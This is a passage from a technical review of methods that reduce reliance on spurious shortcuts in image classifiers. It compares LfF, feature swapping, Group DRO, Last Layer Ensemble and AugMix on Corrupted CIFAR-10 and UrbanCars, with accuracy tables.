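| 95% | Ordinary training | 98% | 39% | 58 points |
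| 95% | LfF | 63% | 60% | 3 points |
| 99% | Ordinary training | 99% | 14% | 85 points |
| 99% | LfF | 58% | 40% | 18 points |

At 95% alignment, LfF almost eliminates the reliance. But the network still recognises only about 60% of the objects, compared with 80% for a network trained without the link, and its accuracy on aligned images falls by 35 points. This may be because it learns mainly from the 2,500 conflicting images and makes little use of the other 47,500.

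The method also depends on how biased the first network is. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second network's accuracy at 99% alignment was only 25.2%.

### Making new conflicting images

Lee and colleagues tried to make better use of the aligned images. They first tested whether showing the conflicting images more often was enough. When conflicting images made up 50% of each batch, accuracy was 33.1% with a pool of 500 conflicting images and 47.0% with a pool of 2,500. The larger pool gave 36.7% without this oversampling, so heavily repeating the smaller pool was still worse than having more conflicting images.

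Their method therefore creates new combinations of object and corruption. It trains one encoder to represent the object and another to represent the corruption, using LfF's loss and weights to separate the two. After 10,000 training steps, it starts swapping corruption features between images in a batch, so the object features of a brightened cat might be paired with the corruption features of a pixelated ship. These pairs work like conflicting images, and their object features can come from any image in the training set.

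On Nam and colleagues' two sets of corruptions, feature swapping reached 36.9% and 36.5% at 99.5% alignment, compared with 34.0% and 35.1% for LfF in the same study. The advantage is small, and LfF's result on one of the sets varied by four points between runs. The study also reports, without explanation, two different results for the full method at 99% alignment on its own version of the dataset, 36.5% in the main comparison and 52.3% in the table that tests the method's components.

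### Do the gains hold up in repeat runs?

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, reran both methods on datasets generated with different random seeds, whereas the earlier papers had varied only the networks' starting weights. They also tested their own, simpler formula for weighting training examples, (1 − p)^q, where p is the biased network's probability for the correct class.

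| Alignment ratio | Ordinary training | LfF | Feature swapping | Simpler weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 66.8% |
| 90% | 57.1% | 59.3% | 53.5% | 61.3% |
| 95% | 46.9% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 55.6% |
| 98% | 34.9% | 47.3% | 37.0% | 43.7% |
| 99% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 31.2% | 35.2% |
| 99.5% | 22.3% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 27.3% |

LfF still helps at high alignment. Feature swapping beats LfF only at 99.5% alignment and is no better than ordinary training at 95%. At 80%, ordinary training has the highest score, and LfF lowered accuracy on Colored MNIST from 94.9% to 70.2%. Applying LfF as a precaution, without knowing whether the data contain a strong shortcut, could therefore greatly reduce accuracy.

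Zhao, Chen and colleagues also ran the methods under identical conditions in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023). On the first set at 99.5% alignment, ordinary training scored 17.9%, LfF 34.6% (standard deviation 2.3 points) and feature swapping 35.6% (standard deviation 4.6 points). These runs don't show whether LfF or feature swapping is better either.

Zhao and colleagues explain why fixed weights lose their effect during training. The size of an image's gradient at the network's outputs is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. In a batch with 253 images that fit the shortcut (aligned) and 3 that contradict it (conflicting), multiplying each aligned image's loss by 3/253 gives the two groups equal total gradients while p is 0.1 for every image. Later, when the network has memorised the conflicting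 images, p is 0.99 for them and 0.9 for the aligned ones. The conflicting images then contribute 3 · 0.01 = 0.03 and the aligned ones 0.30, ten times as much, so the network returns to the shortcut. Their remedy, gradient alignment, recomputes the weight in every batch to keep the two totals balanced.

One method finds the conflicting images by training two biased networks and comparing their confidence on each image. Both networks learn from an image if both classify it confidently, and skip it if neither does. If only one is confident, it has probably memorised the image, so the method reverses that network's gradient update to make it unlearn the image.

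The combined method reached 50.0% on the second set at 99% alignment, compared with 20.6% for ordinary training and 42.2% for LfF. That set doesn't include brightness or contrast, so the result isn't evidence about either. On the first set, Zhao and colleagues describe their results only as competitive.

*BiasEdit* (2026) tests a harder case by removing all conflicting images from the training set. Existing methods depend on finding such images, and without them they often did worse than random guessing on conflicting test images. The paper's own method detects the likely cue and edits training images to create the missing combinations, which improved accuracy considerably. The paper also mentions an earlier practice of keeping the version of a network with the best conflict accuracy *on the test set*, which inflates published scores. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), which uses Corrupted CIFAR-10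 among other datasets, looks for an unbiased subnetwork inside an ordinarily trained network.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Corrupted CIFAR-10 has only one planted cue per image. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 loses, compared with images like those in training, when one or both cues don't match the car.

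| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| LfF | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When Group DRO was given only background labels, the model's reliance on the object more than doubled, and when it was given only object labels, reliance on the background rose instead. The dataset's proportions help to explain this, because 95% of training images with a misleading background still have a matching object. Giving these images more weight makes the background a less useful cue but leaves the object as useful as before.

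LfF, which uses no shortcut labels, has the same problem. After one epoch, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of test images and the object in 60.6%. A biased network therefore mostly picks out images with a misleading background, so images with a misleading object get too little extra weight.

Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation, plus a classifier that estimates which layer suits a given image. This method did best overall, but someone has to name the shortcuts in advance. The problem persists in newer networks. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) applied debiasing methods to frozen CLIP features and found that, on UrbanCars, most had lower accuracy in the worst group than a plain linear classifier.

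Stojnić and colleagues observed the opposite with image processing. They trained a linear layer only against JPEG compression, but it also made networks less sensitive to resizing and to the camera used, which they say contradicts Li and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in an image's fine detail, so a layer that suppresses this detail weakens all of them. A background and a cow beside the car have little in common, and a network that loses one can still lower its training loss by using the other. None of these studies tested whether brightness and contrast behave like the traces in fine detail or like the background and the cow. Brightness and contrast are separate properties of an image, so it would be safer to randomise both.

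### Do better corruption scores go with less reliance?

None of these papers reports both a CIFAR-10-C score and conflict accuracy on class-correlated Corrupted CIFAR-10 for the same method. Nam and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used only random crops and mirroring as augmentation, so their scores don't show what colour jitter or AugMix would do. Filling this gap would take little compute. One could train with each recipe on the class-correlated set and measure conflict accuracy, then train with the same recipes on clean CIFAR-10 and test on CIFAR-10-C.

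The two should come apart for at least one method, recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics, which raises corruption scores without changing the network's weights.

Stojnić and colleagues come closest to measuring both reliance and accuracy on corrupted images. Their augmentations about halved the distraction by JPEG compression but raised ImageNet-C accuracy only from 44.2% to 45.0%. Accuracy rose more on ImageNet-R, from 34.5% to 37.7%, and on a set of sketches, from 26.4% to 30.0%. The linear layer tended to help most on these test sets for the encoders most sensitive to processing, and sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

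AugMix is well established as a way to improve accuracy on corrupted images, but the evidence that it reduces reliance on shortcuts is mixed. On UrbanCars it reduced reliance on the background and barely changed reliance on the object. Li and colleagues also tested it on a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark. They added a similar watermark to the test images and measured how much accuracy on cartons rose. It rose 30 points with ordinary training and 38 with AugMix, which they interpret as stronger reliance. But ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the difference is four images, and they had retrained only the last layer of each network for this comparison. When the whole network was trained, accuracy on cartons rose 40 points with ordinary training and 36 with AugMix. Across all classes, the watermark lowered the accuracy of these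 fully trained networks by 26.7 points with ordinary training and 16.8 with AugMix.
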